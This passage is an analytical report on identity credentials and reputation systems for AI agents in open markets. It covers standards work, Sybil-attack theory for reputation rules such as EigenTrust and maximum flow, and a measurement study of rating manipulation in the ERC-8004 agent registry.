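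In July the IETF held an exploratory session on whether to set up a working group for agent protocols. According to the IETF's slides, the WIMSE group would handle the identity of running software, the OAuth group would handle authorisation, and A2A and MCP would stay with the Linux Foundation. The chairs explained in the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* that the proposed group could coordinate with this work but not direct it. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that participants favoured creating the group by 154 to 51 but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38.

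In May, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a session on tracing agents' actions across companies, because agents increasingly act across services that different organisations administer. The IETF declined the request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, on 6 July, but a session under the same name took place at its November meeting in San Francisco. The IETF excluded presentations of draft solutions from the agenda and set aside half an hour to discuss the scope and charter of a possible group. Work on a common audit trail was therefore still at the stage of deciding what a group should work on.

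At the same meeting, participants in a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running instance of it (Flanagan, 2026, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*). OAuth's identifiers have not always distinguished between the two. If C starts a sub-agent to fetch a reading, the existing standards don't make clear whether the buyer should see C's identity, the sub-agent's or both.

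In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was also at an early stage. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity in February and received about 650 responses. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said that standards are normally much more mature when the centre starts this kind of project. More respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to replace them. NIST next aims to produce baseline requirements for identifying agents, telling them apart from people and establishing who delegated authority to them.

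A W3C community group discussed another delegation framework, MCPI, in April. W3C's *Minutes, CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) also record that the group had begun enforcing a ban on AI agents on its mailing list, so that it could attribute every message to a person.

### Honest signatures on bad providers

Even with a finished standard, C could pass all six checks and still sell stale readings. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that a registration authority establishes who an agent is and does not judge whether it behaves well. They expect auditors to report on how well a company runs its agents, and separate scoring services to report on the agents' conduct.

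The argument for credentials is that they make other remedies possible. If C's credential names a registered company, the freight company knows whom to sue, and C's operator has a reputation to lose. This works best against companies with assets in a country whose courts the buyer can use. Nobody will sue a shell company abroad over a nine-cent purchase, so in that case the credential gives the buyer little protection.

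A credential also does little to stop a party from acquiring many identities if the issuer will grant them. Under ANS, the owner of one domain can create any number of subdomains and register an agent at each. Courtney and colleagues set a capacity target of 1,000 registrations an hour for a registration authority, which suits software that changes often but would not slow an attacker. A buyer can treat all agents under one domain as one provider, but D's operator can then buy sixty domains, each for the price of a few hundred wind readings.

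The LEI is a better basis for grouping because it stays with a company across domains. Courtney and colleagues include it as an optional field so that a scoring service can combine the records of all agents that share one, but an attacker will leave the field blank. The buyer could refuse agents without an LEI, but that would shut out hobbyists and many small companies. Someone who owns five shell companies could also still obtain five LEIs.

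### Careless and colluding issuers

All of this assumes that the issuer does its job. An issuer that skips its checks, or that D's operator secretly owns, can sign valid credentials for any number of companies. Courtney and colleagues warn that their protections fail if the operators of the registration authority and the log collude, and that one company may run both. Their main remedy is to publish regular fingerprints of the log on an independent ledger. The operators then cannot rewrite the log's history unnoticed, but they can still enter a false registration.

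A public log still helps because it lets outsiders see what an issuer has done. If an obscure issuer registers 4,000 weather agents in one night, rivals and researchers can notice and warn buyers. Such warnings can have consequences, as the web's certificate system has shown. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar obtained false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. But the false certificates were detected only after attackers had used one, and the Dutch government had to replace certificates on its own websites. Removing an issuer also hurts its honest customers, so buyers are slow to remove a large one.

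Buyers could instead limit how much any one issuer counts. Suppose the freight company considers at most three providers from each issuer. A corrupt issuer can then supply only three false providers, however many credentials it signs. But if D's operator can set up twenty issuers, it can supply sixty. With a cap of k identities per issuer and m corrupt issuers, the attacker gets up to k × m identities, so the cap helps only when m is hard to increase. Otherwise the attacker can carry out a Sybil attack by creating issuers instead of providers. The cap also gives an issuer with 10,000 honest customers no more weight than one with three.

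An anchor can keep m small by accrediting issuers in person, with audits, fees and a legal contract. The best argument for a chain of credentials is that fifty issuers are much easier to examine thoroughly than 550,000 agents. But the anchor must also be honest, and Douceur's result implies that the buyer has to judge that from outside the network.

### The power to exclude

An anchor that can exclude false companies can also exclude honest ones. For example, the national weather service might refuse a licence to a cheaper rival because it sells forecasts of its own. Under Hood's rules, an agent with only an asserted affiliation may do little more than query documents and knowledge unless it obtains a further certificate. Financial transactions and work with other organisations require the top tier. If many markets adopted such rules, an agent that lost its credential could no longer trade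 in them.

Supporters reply that buyers can accept several anchors. Hood lets each buyer keep its own list, and Courtney and colleagues would let any organisation run a registration authority. These choices limit an anchor's power only if buyers use them. Web users could choose which certificate authorities to accept, but almost all leave the choice to a few browser and operating system makers. Agent operators will probably do the same with whatever list their software supplies. Courtney and colleagues also envisage a market of competing registration authorities, but they leave that market and the rules for settling disputes to future work. Until these exist, an excluded operator has few places to appeal.

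### The cost to privacy

The same kind of credential that lets the freight company trace C also lets others trace the freight company. If the company's agent shows the same key to every provider, those providers could pool their records and work out that a ship is due at the harbour on Thursday. In Flanagan's more personal example, someone asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Browsing records would show visits to airline websites, while the agent's instructions would reveal the illness, the budget and the interview.

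Audit trails increase this risk because they are supposed to be complete. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) aims to let investigators reconstruct the full chain from a user's intent to the final action, including every delegation. That would help the freight company identify which agent introduced a false reading. It would also create a record of what each person wanted, which someone could steal or demand. Public logs raise a related problem, since nobody can remove an entry that links a company to an agent.

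Flanagan replies that services often need less information than they ask for. C needs to know that the buying agent is allowed to spend a dollar, and it can learn this without knowing which employee gave the instruction. Some verifiable credentials let the holder reveal one fact and hide the rest. Revocation checks can be more private too. In the W3C's status list format, a buyer downloads the status of at least 131,072 credentials at once, so the issuer cannot tell which one the buyer is checking.

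However, hiding identities makes Sybil attacks easier, because a party that uses a different pseudonym each time looks like many parties. Cryptographers have partly solved this with credentials that produce one fixed pseudonym for each market. D's operator would always appear under the same name in the weather catalogue, and under an unrelated name in a market for translations. Buyers in one market could count it once and remember its conduct, but nobody could link its activities across the two. This works only if the issuer gives each party a single credential. If it gave D's operator fifty, the operator would have fifty pseudonyms in the weather catalogue.

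## Reputation scores and whether fake identities can raise them

Since credentials don't show whether provider C's wind readings are good, the freight company can also look at what earlier buyers reported. The simplest summary is the share of positive reports. If 36 buyers were satisfied with C and 4 were not, C scores 36/40, or 0.90.

This rule gives a perfect score to a provider with a single satisfied customer. The beta reputation formula, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002, avoids that by adding one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one. A provider with g good reports and b bad ones then scores

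(g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

C's score becomes 37/42, or 0.88. A provider with one good report gets 0.67, and a provider with no reports gets 0.50. The name refers to the beta distribution in statistics. If a buyer first assumes that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and treats each report as an independent trial, the formula gives the probability that the provider will succeed next time.

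Fake customers break the assumption of independent trials. Suppose provider D has 3 good reports and 7 bad ones from real buyers, which give it a score of 4/12, or 0.33. Its operator then posts good reports from 200 fake customers, and D's score rises to 204/212, or 0.96. Only 56 would have been enough to overtake C. If the 200 fake customers also give C bad reports, C's score drops to 37/242, or 0.15. The formula counts each identity separately, so it counts the operator's opinion 200 times. More honest reports only raise the number of fakes the operator needs, because enough fakes can bring D's score close to 1 however bad its real record is.

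Averages are still in use, including in a public registry of AI agents, and they can mislead even when every report is true. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) studies routers, programs that assign each task to one of several AI agents. The test environment checks every result, so agents cannot fake them. An agent may have few results in a particular skill, so the router also counts its results in related skills, at a reduced weight β. If an agent has one perfect result in an easier related skill and none in the skill that the task needs, its estimated score is (β × 1) / (β × 1) = 1. The β cancels, so reducing it does not help, and the agent ranks above an honest specialist that succeeds nine times in ten. In one experiment, a single result of this kind was enough to make the router choose the wrong agent. The loss in quality, compared with always choosing the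 best agent for the skill, rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The imaginary reports in the beta formula would weaken this attack. With β at 0.1, the newcomer would score only 1.1/2.1, or 0.52, although a few hundred easy results would bring it close to 1 again. Xia and Wang defend against the attack by ignoring related skills until an agent has some record in the skill needed. They found that this limits the damage but does not prevent it, and they do not claim to resist Sybil attacks.

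The freight company could instead ignore strangers' reports and remember only its own purchases, but it would lose most of the benefit of reputation. In a model from Loiseau's lectures, *Network Economics* (2016), players meet in random pairs. Two players who cooperate get 1 each. When one cheats a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1, and when both cheat, neither gets anything. If everyone can see who has cheated before, cooperation is stable when players value the next round's payoff at least half as much as this round's. If each of 100 players remembers only its own partners, they have to value the next round's payoff about 99 per cent as much, because a cheat rarely meets the same victim again.

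### EigenTrust

A buyer can use strangers' reports more safely if it weights each one by how much it trusts the reporter. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed a way to do this for file-sharing networks, where hostile machines were offering fake files. The auction site eBay simply added up a member's ratings from the previous six months. EigenTrust instead weights each rating by the rater's own reputation, which depends on how others rate the rater.

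1. Each agent i counts its satisfactory dealings with agent j and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones. The result is sᵢⱼ.
2. Agent i replaces negative results with zero and divides each by their sum, so that cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σⱼ max(sᵢⱼ, 0). These shares form the matrix C, in which each row adds up to 1.
3. The designers choose a restart vector p, which divides one unit of trust among the agents, and a restart weight a between 0 and 1.
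4. Starting with t = p, the system calculates (1 − a)Cᵀt + a·p, uses the result as the new t, and repeats until t stops changing.

In each round, every agent passes its trust to the agents it has rated well, and the system redistributes a fraction a of all trust according to p. The final scores therefore satisfy t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + a·p. For example, a buyer whose results are +6 for C, +2 for A and −3 for D passes three quarters of its trust to C, one quarter to A and none to D. An agent that has rated nobody well passes its trust to the agents in p. In a simulation by Kamvar and colleagues with 1,000 machines, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

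Because each row of C adds up to 1, an agent can only distribute the trust it has received, and high praise does not create more. Bad reports from fake customers do no damage either, because C treats a negative result the same as no dealings. But this discards real warnings too, so a provider that has cheated ten buyers looks the same to them as one they have never used. The scores are also relative, so two providers with equal scores could both be excellent or both mediocre.

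How well EigenTrust resists fake identities depends mainly on p. Suppose a market has 100 honest identities and 900 fakes. The honest ones rate only each other well, the fakes do the same, and p gives every identity an equal share. Let H be the total trust that the honest identities hold. All the trust they pass on stays among them, and they receive 100/1,000 of each restart, so

H = (1 − a)H + 0.1a

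aH = 0.1a

H = 0.1

The fakes hold the other 90 per cent for any value of a, even though no honest agent has rated any of them well.

Now suppose that p gives trust only to a few pre-trusted honest agents, and that a is 0.15. Each honest agent mistakenly gives 1 per cent of its outgoing trust to fakes, which never give any back. Let F be the fakes' total. They receive 1 per cent of what the honest agents pass on and keep everything they pass to each other, so

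F = 0.85 × [0.01(1 − F) + F]

F = 0.0085 + 0.8415F

F = 0.0085 / 0.1585 ≈ 0.054

The fakes hold about 5.4 per cent. This share does not depend on how many fakes there are, so nine million would hold no more than nine. They hold more than 1 per cent because trust that reaches them circulates among them until a restart removes it. In general, if honest agents give fakes a share ε of their outgoing trust, F = (1 − a)ε / [a + (1 − a)ε]. At ε = 10 per cent, the fakes would hold 36 per cent. Raising a to 0.5 would cut the original 5.4 per cent to 1 per cent, but the scores would then reflect little beyond the ratings given by the pre-trusted agents and their close contacts.

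Kamvar and colleagues report that EigenTrust greatly reduced bad downloads even when 70 per cent of the machines belonged to a malicious group. They say the pre-trusted machines are essential and that none of them may belong to such a group. They suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers, and leave better methods to later research. In the example, controlling one of ten equally weighted pre-trusted agents would raise the attacker's share from 5.4 to about 15 per cent. A pre-trusted agent is therefore much like a trust anchor, and a market has to choose one by some means other than the ratings.

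In the distributed version, fake identities can also take over the calculation of scores. To prevent agents from inflating their own scores, several other machines calculate each agent's score and settle any disagreement by majority vote, with one vote per identity. If 90 per cent of identities are fake and three identities chosen at random calculate each score, the fakes have a majority 97 per cent of the time and can report any score. A market could avoid this by letting each buyer calculate the scores itself from signed ratings.

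### Raising a score and raising a rank

If the pre-trusted agents are honest, EigenTrust limits the total trust that fake identities can hold. Whether a party gains by creating them is a separate question, and most later work on it uses the definitions in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005).

Let G be a trust network in which each edge carries an amount of trust, and let F(G, v) be the score a rule gives identity v. The owner of v may replace it with a set U of identities, which produces a new network G′. The owner can create any edges within U and divide the trust that others placed in v among the members of U, but can't increase the total of that trust. Merging U back into one identity must restore G.

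- A rule is value-Sybil-proof if no member of U can ever score more than v did. That is, F(G′, u) ≤ F(G, v) for every u in U.
- A rule is rank-Sybil-proof if no member of U can ever catch up with an outsider that ranked above v. That is, if F(G, w) > F(G, v), then F(G′, w) > F(G′, u) for every u in U.

Some buyers accept any provider whose score is above a threshold, while others compare scores and pick the highest-ranked provider in the catalogue. An attacker that can lower its rivals' scores can improve its rank without raising its own score.

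EigenTrust fails both tests, even with honest pre-trusted agents. In a variant of the second example, all the mistaken trust goes to D. If D has no other identities and passes its trust to honest agents, it holds 0.84 per cent of all trust, slightly less than the average honest agent. D then creates one fake identity, D2, and the two rate each other so heavily that D's other ratings hardly count. D2 receives 85 per cent of D's trust and returns 85 per cent of that. D's share rises to 0.0085 × 0.946 / (1 − 0.85²), or 2.9 per cent, three times that of the average honest agent.

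### A copy of the whole market

A rule is symmetric if it treats all identities alike, so renaming them changes only the names beside the scores. The beta formula is symmetric, and so is EigenTrust when p is spread evenly. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric rule is rank-Sybil-proof unless it always gives everyone the same score.

The proof starts with any network in which some identity v scores less than the best-rated identity, w. The owner of v creates a copy of every identity in the network, including v, and of every edge between them. No edge connects the copies to the originals. This attack is permitted because merging all the copies into v restores the original network. Swapping every original with its copy leaves the enlarged network unchanged, so a symmetric rule must give w and its copy w′ the same score. The owner of v, whose identity ranked below w, now also owns w′, which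 ranks equal to w.

In the weather market, D's operator could read the public ratings, create a new key for every buyer and seller, and post the same ratings between the new keys, all without help from any real customer. The catalogue would then contain two versions of C with identical records. If the operator made nine copies of the market, a buyer choosing at random among the top-rated providers would pick a fake one nine times in ten.

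Proving the same for value takes one more assumption, that a separate group of identities does not affect everyone else's scores. Averages satisfy this assumption. Under it, w′ scores as much as w originally did, which is more than v did. A symmetric rule could avoid this result by cutting every score drastically whenever a new identity joined, but no market would want such a rule.

Limiting each party to a few fakes doesn't help much. According to Loiseau, no symmetric rule is rank-Sybil-proof even if an attacker can add only one identity. A registry could use information from outside the network, such as dates, to prefer the older of two identical records. This would defeat a simple copy, but a patient attacker could create its identities early.

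### Trust measured from one viewpoint

A rule can also treat identities differently by measuring trust from the buyer's position. The freight company's agent knows which identity is its own, and in the copied market no chain of trust leads from that identity to any of the copies. If a provider's score depends only on chains of trust that start at the buyer's identity, every copy scores zero. The proof no longer applies, because swapping originals and copies would also swap the buyer's identity with its copy.

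Scores then differ between buyers, which is reasonable because buyers have different reasons to trust each provider. But a new buyer that trusts nobody gets no scores, and a provider far from the buyer's contacts may score badly through no fault of its own. A fixed viewpoint is also not enough to stop fake identities from raising scores. EigenTrust with pre-trusted agents has one, and D still tripled its score by passing trust back and forth with D2.

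Maximum flow prevents that gain. It treats each edge as a pipe whose capacity is the trust on that edge. A provider's score is the largest amount that can flow to it from the buyer if no pipe carries more than its capacity and everyone in between passes on exactly what they receive. Suppose the freight company trusts a port agency with 10 units and a tug operator with 6. The port agency trusts C with 8 and D with 2, and the tug operator trusts C with 3 and D with 1. C can receive 8 + 3 = 11 units, and D can receive 2 + 1 = 3.

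D's operator can now create a million identities and place unlimited trust in each, but none of them can receive more than 3 units. The proof starts with any group S that includes the freight company but not the identity being scored. Each member's net outflow, the flow going out minus the flow coming in, is zero except for the freight company's, so the net outflows add up to the total flow to that identity. Flow between two members of S cancels in this sum because it goes out of one and into the other. The sum therefore equals the flow leaving S minus any flow coming back, which can't exceed the capacity of the edges that lead out of S.

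If S contains all the honest identities, those edges are the cut between the honest part of the network and the attacker's part. Every edge the attacker can create starts on its own side, so none adds to the cut's capacity. D's operator can raise its limit only by getting honest parties to trust it more, either by earning that trust or by deceiving them.

Maximum flow is value-Sybil-proof for the same reason. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the maximum flow to v equals the capacity of the smallest cut between the buyer and v. If v's owner replaces v with a set of identities, they all lie on v's side of that cut. Others' total trust in the set is the same as their trust in v was, so the cut's capacity doesn't change and no identity in the set can receive more flow than v did.

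It is not rank-Sybil-proof, however. Suppose the freight company trusts D with 3 units and C with 2, and D trusts C with 2. C scores 4, with 2 coming directly from the company and 2 through D, while D scores 3. D's operator then splits D into D1, which receives the company's 3 units, and D2, which trusts C. The operator draws no edge from D1 to D2, so no trust reaches C through D2. C drops to 2, and D1 ranks first with 3. D could get the same result without a fake identity by withdrawing its good rating of C, so a market that ranks providers by flow gives them a reason to withhold honest praise from rivals.

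PathRank, another of Loiseau's examples, is Sybil-proof in both senses. It gives each edge a length, shorter for stronger trust, and ranks identities by the shortest path from the viewpoint. Fakes can't shorten the path to their owner, because every path to a fake runs through trust that honest parties placed in the owner. The owner also can't lower the rank of a better-ranked rival, because the rival's shortest path can't run through the owner. If it did, the rival would be further away than the owner. PathRank's drawback is that it uses only one path, so a provider that fifty of the buyer's contacts trust may rank no higher than one that a single contact trusts equally strongly.

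| Rule | Treats all identities alike | Value-Sybil-proof | Rank-Sybil-proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of good reports, or beta formula | Yes | No | No |
| EigenTrust with p spread evenly | Yes | No | No |
| EigenTrust with pre-trusted agents | No | No | No |
| Maximum flow from the buyer | No | Yes | No |
| PathRank from the buyer | No | Yes | Yes |

Both definitions apply only to the attacker's best identity, so neither limits how many high-scoring identities the attacker can have. Under maximum flow, D and its million fakes could each score 3 if the buyer calculates each score separately. A buyer that accepts any provider with a score of at least 2 would accept them all.

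### Scores that identities can spend

Having many identities with moderately good scores is especially useful where agents use up their scores to get something. Suppose weather agents share readings for free, and each agent serves whoever has contributed the most. Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, call a rule for scoring such contributions an accounting mechanism. An agent's score in this kind of exchange falls as it consumes other agents' work, whereas a website keeps its high search ranking as visitors arrive. An operator with many fake identities can use up the score of one and then switch to another. Similarly, in a paid market, an operator can sell one batch of invented readings through each fake that has an acceptable score, then abandon that fake.

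Seuken and Parkes consider mechanisms that meet four conditions:

- Agents that have neither done nor received any work do not affect anyone else's score.
- Renaming agents does not change their scores from a given agent's viewpoint.
- A single report from an agent's trading partner can, in at least one situation, raise a complete stranger above the default score.
- Nobody can raise their own score or lower another agent's by submitting a false report.

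The second condition is weaker than the symmetry in Cheng and Friedman's theorem because it keeps the viewpoint fixed. Maximum flow from the buyer satisfies this condition. Even so, Seuken and Parkes conclude that any mechanism meeting all four conditions allows a "strongly beneficial" attack, in which either the fakes consume work although the attacker does none, or the ratio of work consumed to work done grows without limit.

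The proof involves an agent i, its trading partner j and a stranger k. If k does some work for j, and j reports it, k's score rises enough for i to serve k. Now suppose j invents an agent s and reports that s did the same work. To i, s and k differ only in name, so s gets the same score and i serves it too. When s has used up its score, j invents another agent. In one illustration, i and j have each done 10 units of work for the other, and j then reports that each of its fakes has done 10 units for j.

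Requiring more reports offers limited protection. Seuken and Parkes describe a method that recalculates every score with each possible group of up to K agents left out, and keeps the lowest result. If an agent's influence on others' scores is limited by the work it has done, this stops strongly beneficial attacks that use K or fewer fakes, though attackers can still make limited gains. With 1,000 agents and K = 2, a straightforward implementation would recalculate the scores about 500,000 times for each viewpoint. The method also discards honest evidence, because an agent with reports from only K others gets the default score. Seuken and Parkes think it could help where a third identity costs much more than the first two, as when someone already has one internet address at home and another at work. An agent's key costs almost nothing, so an attacker would create K + 1 fakes.

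*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) identifies a flaw in the proof of the impossibility result. For agent i to believe agent j's reports, j must already have done some work for i, and this counts as part of the work the attack requires. That total is therefore above zero, and the proof does not show that the ratio of the attacker's gain to this work grows without limit. According to the paper, Seuken and Parkes agreed.

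The result holds again if adding another fake doesn't reduce the scores of the earlier ones. Suppose D has done 3 units of real work for the freight company and reports that each of 1,000 fakes has worked for D. If one fake can obtain 3 units of work in return, 1,000 can obtain 3,000, though D has still done only 3. Stannat and colleagues call this a parallel attack. They also describe a serial attack, in which each fake reports work by the next one in a chain, and prove a similar result for mechanisms in which later fakes score at least as well as earlier ones. They say that existing mechanisms, including one based on maximum flow, have both properties.

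Stannat and colleagues describe maximum flow as both value- and rank-Sybil-proof, but Cheng and Friedman define the terms differently. The example in which D splits in two to overtake C shows that maximum flow fails their rank test. Stannat and colleagues are still correct in their main point about maximum flow, which is that a party can profit without limit from all its fakes together even if no single fake ever outscores it.

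They then prove a positive result. A mechanism resists strongly beneficial Sybil attacks, measured by the total score of the fakes, if it meets five conditions:

- An agent scores above zero only if a chain of reported work connects it to the viewpoint.
- An agent at the end of several chains scores no more than the sum of what each chain would give it alone.
- An agent at the end of a chain scores no more than the weakest link in that chain allows.
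- Any number of fakes that one agent vouches for directly score no more in total than one of them would alone.
- The scores in an endless chain of fakes add up to a finite total.

The proof also uses a condition that the theorem does not list separately, which is that a fake vouched for by another fake scores no more than the other fake would alone. With these limits, D's 1,000 fakes would have to share a score of 3. Honest newcomers would lose out too. If a reliable port agency introduced ten good weather providers, the ten would share the credit that one of them could have had. Stannat and colleagues accept this as an unavoidable trade-off between resisting fakes and rewarding contributions.

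The protection also rules out only unlimited gain, so a mechanism would still pass if an attacker could get 1,000 units of work for every unit it did. And a limit on scores limits stolen work only if the two are closely related. For example, personalised PageRank, which works much like EigenTrust with a single pre-trusted agent, produces scores that always add up to 1, so the fakes' total score can't grow without limit. But an attacker can still get unlimited work by creating one fake and having the two identities report large amounts of work for each other, as D did with D2.

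*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) aims for Sybil tolerance, which means accepting that fake identities will exist and limiting what their owner can gain from them.

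## Measured manipulation in an open registry of AI agents

The theorems about reputation rules establish what an attacker could do with fake identities. Researchers can study actual behavior through ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for public registries of agents and feedback. It records every rating on a blockchain, and its built-in summary is a plain average. Authors from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed the standard in August 2025, according to Singh (2026). It has been live on Ethereum since 29 January 2026 and also runs on other blockchains.

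### Three registries

When C's operator registers its agent, the identity registry issues a number and a token that the operator can transfer to someone else. The token can point to a registration file, and the operator can add this pointer later or never. In the file, the operator describes the agent and lists the addresses where others can reach it, but nobody checks that the description is true.

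The reputation registry lets any account rate any agent, except one it owns or has the owner's authority to manage. A rating consists of a number and up to two tags that name what the number measures, such as "uptime". The reviewer can link to a file with more detail, such as the task or a proof of payment, but the registry doesn't require or check the file. Anyone can reply to a rating. Reviewers can withdraw their ratings, but withdrawn ratings stay visible and are marked as withdrawn.

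The validation registry would hold the results of independent checks. C could ask a validator to rerun a job with money at stake, verify a cryptographic proof or rely on secure hardware. But in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xihan Xiong and colleagues found no live validation registry on any of the three blockchains they examined, so for now buyers who use the standard have only the ratings. In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, the developers of AgentChain describe software that would settle disputes and post the verdicts to the registry, but it runs on a test network.

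The rules on who may rate have become looser since the first draft. That draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), required an agent to authorise a client to leave feedback when accepting the client's task. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept this requirement and limited scores to the range from 0 to 100. The version in use has neither rule. Authorisation would not have stopped D's operator from praising itself, since D could authorise its own fake customers. But it would have stopped strangers from giving C bad ratings, which the current version does not do.

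### Who registers and who rates

Xiong and colleagues published their study in June 2026 and revised it in October. They collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base up to 13 May 2026, along with the linked files, transaction fees and related x402 payments. This gave them 173,473 registrations and about 155,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
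| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median fee for one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registered agents are not available for hire. On Ethereum, 53 per cent have no registration file, and nearly half of all registrations came from 446 transactions that each created several agents. The figures of 3, 4 and 15 per cent overstate availability because they count agents that declare a service, whether or not it works.

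The top 1 per cent of wallets on BSC own 12 per cent of the agents there, compared with 58.5 per cent on Ethereum. But two template texts account for 85 per cent of the BSC agents that have a usable description. One party may have spread its agents over many wallets, or a platform may have registered agents for many separate users, and wallet data alone isn't enough to tell which.

### What an average rating would have to satisfy

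Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average must meet before a buyer can rely on it:

- All the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A few hostile ratings cannot move the average far.
- Each rating reflects a real interaction between the reviewer and the agent.
- Manipulating the average costs more than the manipulator can gain.

They conclude that the registry meets none of them.

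The scales differ because the standard lets developers choose their own tags. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* lists tags for uptime in per cent, response time in milliseconds and revenue in dollars. If C has a quality rating of 90 and a response time of 560 milliseconds, its average is 325, and a slower server would raise it further. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those recorded revenue. Even ratings with the same tag can use different scales. Half of the Ethereum ratings tagged "review" were 4 or lower, while a quarter were 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one.

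### How many top ratings an attacker needs

Suppose an agent has n honest ratings with an average of m, and buyers accept agents that average at least τ. An attacker adds k ratings at the highest permitted value, v_max. The new average reaches the threshold if

(nm + k·v_max) / (n + k) ≥ τ

k(v_max − τ) ≥ n(τ − m)

so the smallest sufficient number, rounded up, is

k = ⌈n(τ − m) / (v_max − τ)⌉

If D has 20 ratings that average 70 and the threshold is 90 out of 100, D's operator needs 20 × 20 / 10 = 40 top ratings to reach it. At the median fee, these cost about $0.11 on Base and $2.20 on Ethereum.

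Most agents have far fewer ratings than D, with averages of 2.0 per rated agent on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BSC. The median agent on each chain needed one top rating to reach 90, and between 68 and 88 per cent of agents needed five or fewer. The median cost of moving an agent past 90 was therefore the fee for one rating, which was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base.

Lowering a rival's score takes even fewer ratings. If C has 20 ratings that average 95, two ratings of zero lower the average to 1,900 / 22, or 86.4.

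All this assumes that ratings stop at 100, as they did in the earlier draft. The current registry accepts any value between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸, so D's operator could replace the 40 ratings with a single rating of 490, since (20 × 70 + 490) / 21 = 90. Adding more honest ratings provides no practical protection. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

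The attacker may not need many identities either. The registry lets one account rate the same agent repeatedly, and on Base a single reviewer gave one agent 1,181 ratings. Owners can also easily avoid the ban on rating their own agents by opening another account, because the ban applies only to particular accounts.

### Ratings without a transaction behind them

Xiong and colleagues counted a rating as having evidence if its linked file named a payment, a task or a tool that the reviewer had used. Hardly any ratings met this standard. QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* (2026) shows a typical case from Ethereum, posted the day after the launch. The reviewer gave an agent 80 points and praised how "they" had standardised interactions between agents, but didn't mention any job. In a record from Base, also in the explorer, a reviewer gave an agent 100 points under the tag "privacy", but the comment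 mostly praises ERC-8004 itself. Both records may be genuine, but they wouldn't help a buyer judge the agents' work.

Some customers who had paid might not have said so. The researchers therefore checked whether each reviewer's account on Base had ever paid anyone using the kind of payment that x402 uses. Only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had, and they wrote 5.1 per cent of the ratings.

The paper treats the remaining 94.9 per cent of ratings as certainly unsupported by any x402 payment. This is slightly too strong, because a customer can pay from one account and post the rating from another. For example, one contributor to *ERC-8004* describes company agents whose payments a regulated custodian signs with its own key. Other customers may have used a free service or paid by other means. These cases could account for some of the 94.9 per cent, but probably not most of it, since so few ratings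 refer to any task.

### The gain from a false score

To estimate what a good score is worth, Xiong and colleagues added up the x402 payments each agent on Base had received in its own wallet. Among agents that had received any, the median total was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. The median is 259 times the $0.0027 it costs to push a typical agent over the threshold.

This comparison shows how cheap manipulation is, but payments received are only a proxy for what an attacker could take, because they measure past income, much of which an agent may have earned honestly. D's operator would gain only the orders that the false score attracts before buyers notice, and nothing if buyers ignore the registry. The study measured only what people write to the registry. It did not measure how buyers use it, so it does not show that anyone lost money because of a false score.

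The stakes could also be much higher than $0.70. The count leaves out payments that went through escrow or into wallets shared by several agents. A buyer can also lose far more than the purchase price. For example, a false wind reading bought for nine cents could send a ship into a gale, though the cheating provider would still earn only nine cents.

### Reviewers with the same first funder

Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing who first sent money to each reviewer's account. Every account on these blockchains needs some of the chain's own currency to pay transaction fees, and someone has to send it the first amount. The method groups and flags reviewers who trace back to the same first sender, directly or through another reviewer. It also joins groups on different chains when the same address funded both. It ignores first senders that are smart contracts, which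 are programs on the blockchain, because many unrelated people use them.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings written by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged ratings on agents that also had others | +11.0 points | −9.1 points | −0.2 points |

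If a buyer discards the ratings from flagged reviewers, most rated agents on BSC and Base have no score left. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different shares for this, at 15.5, 72.3 and 89.4 per cent.)

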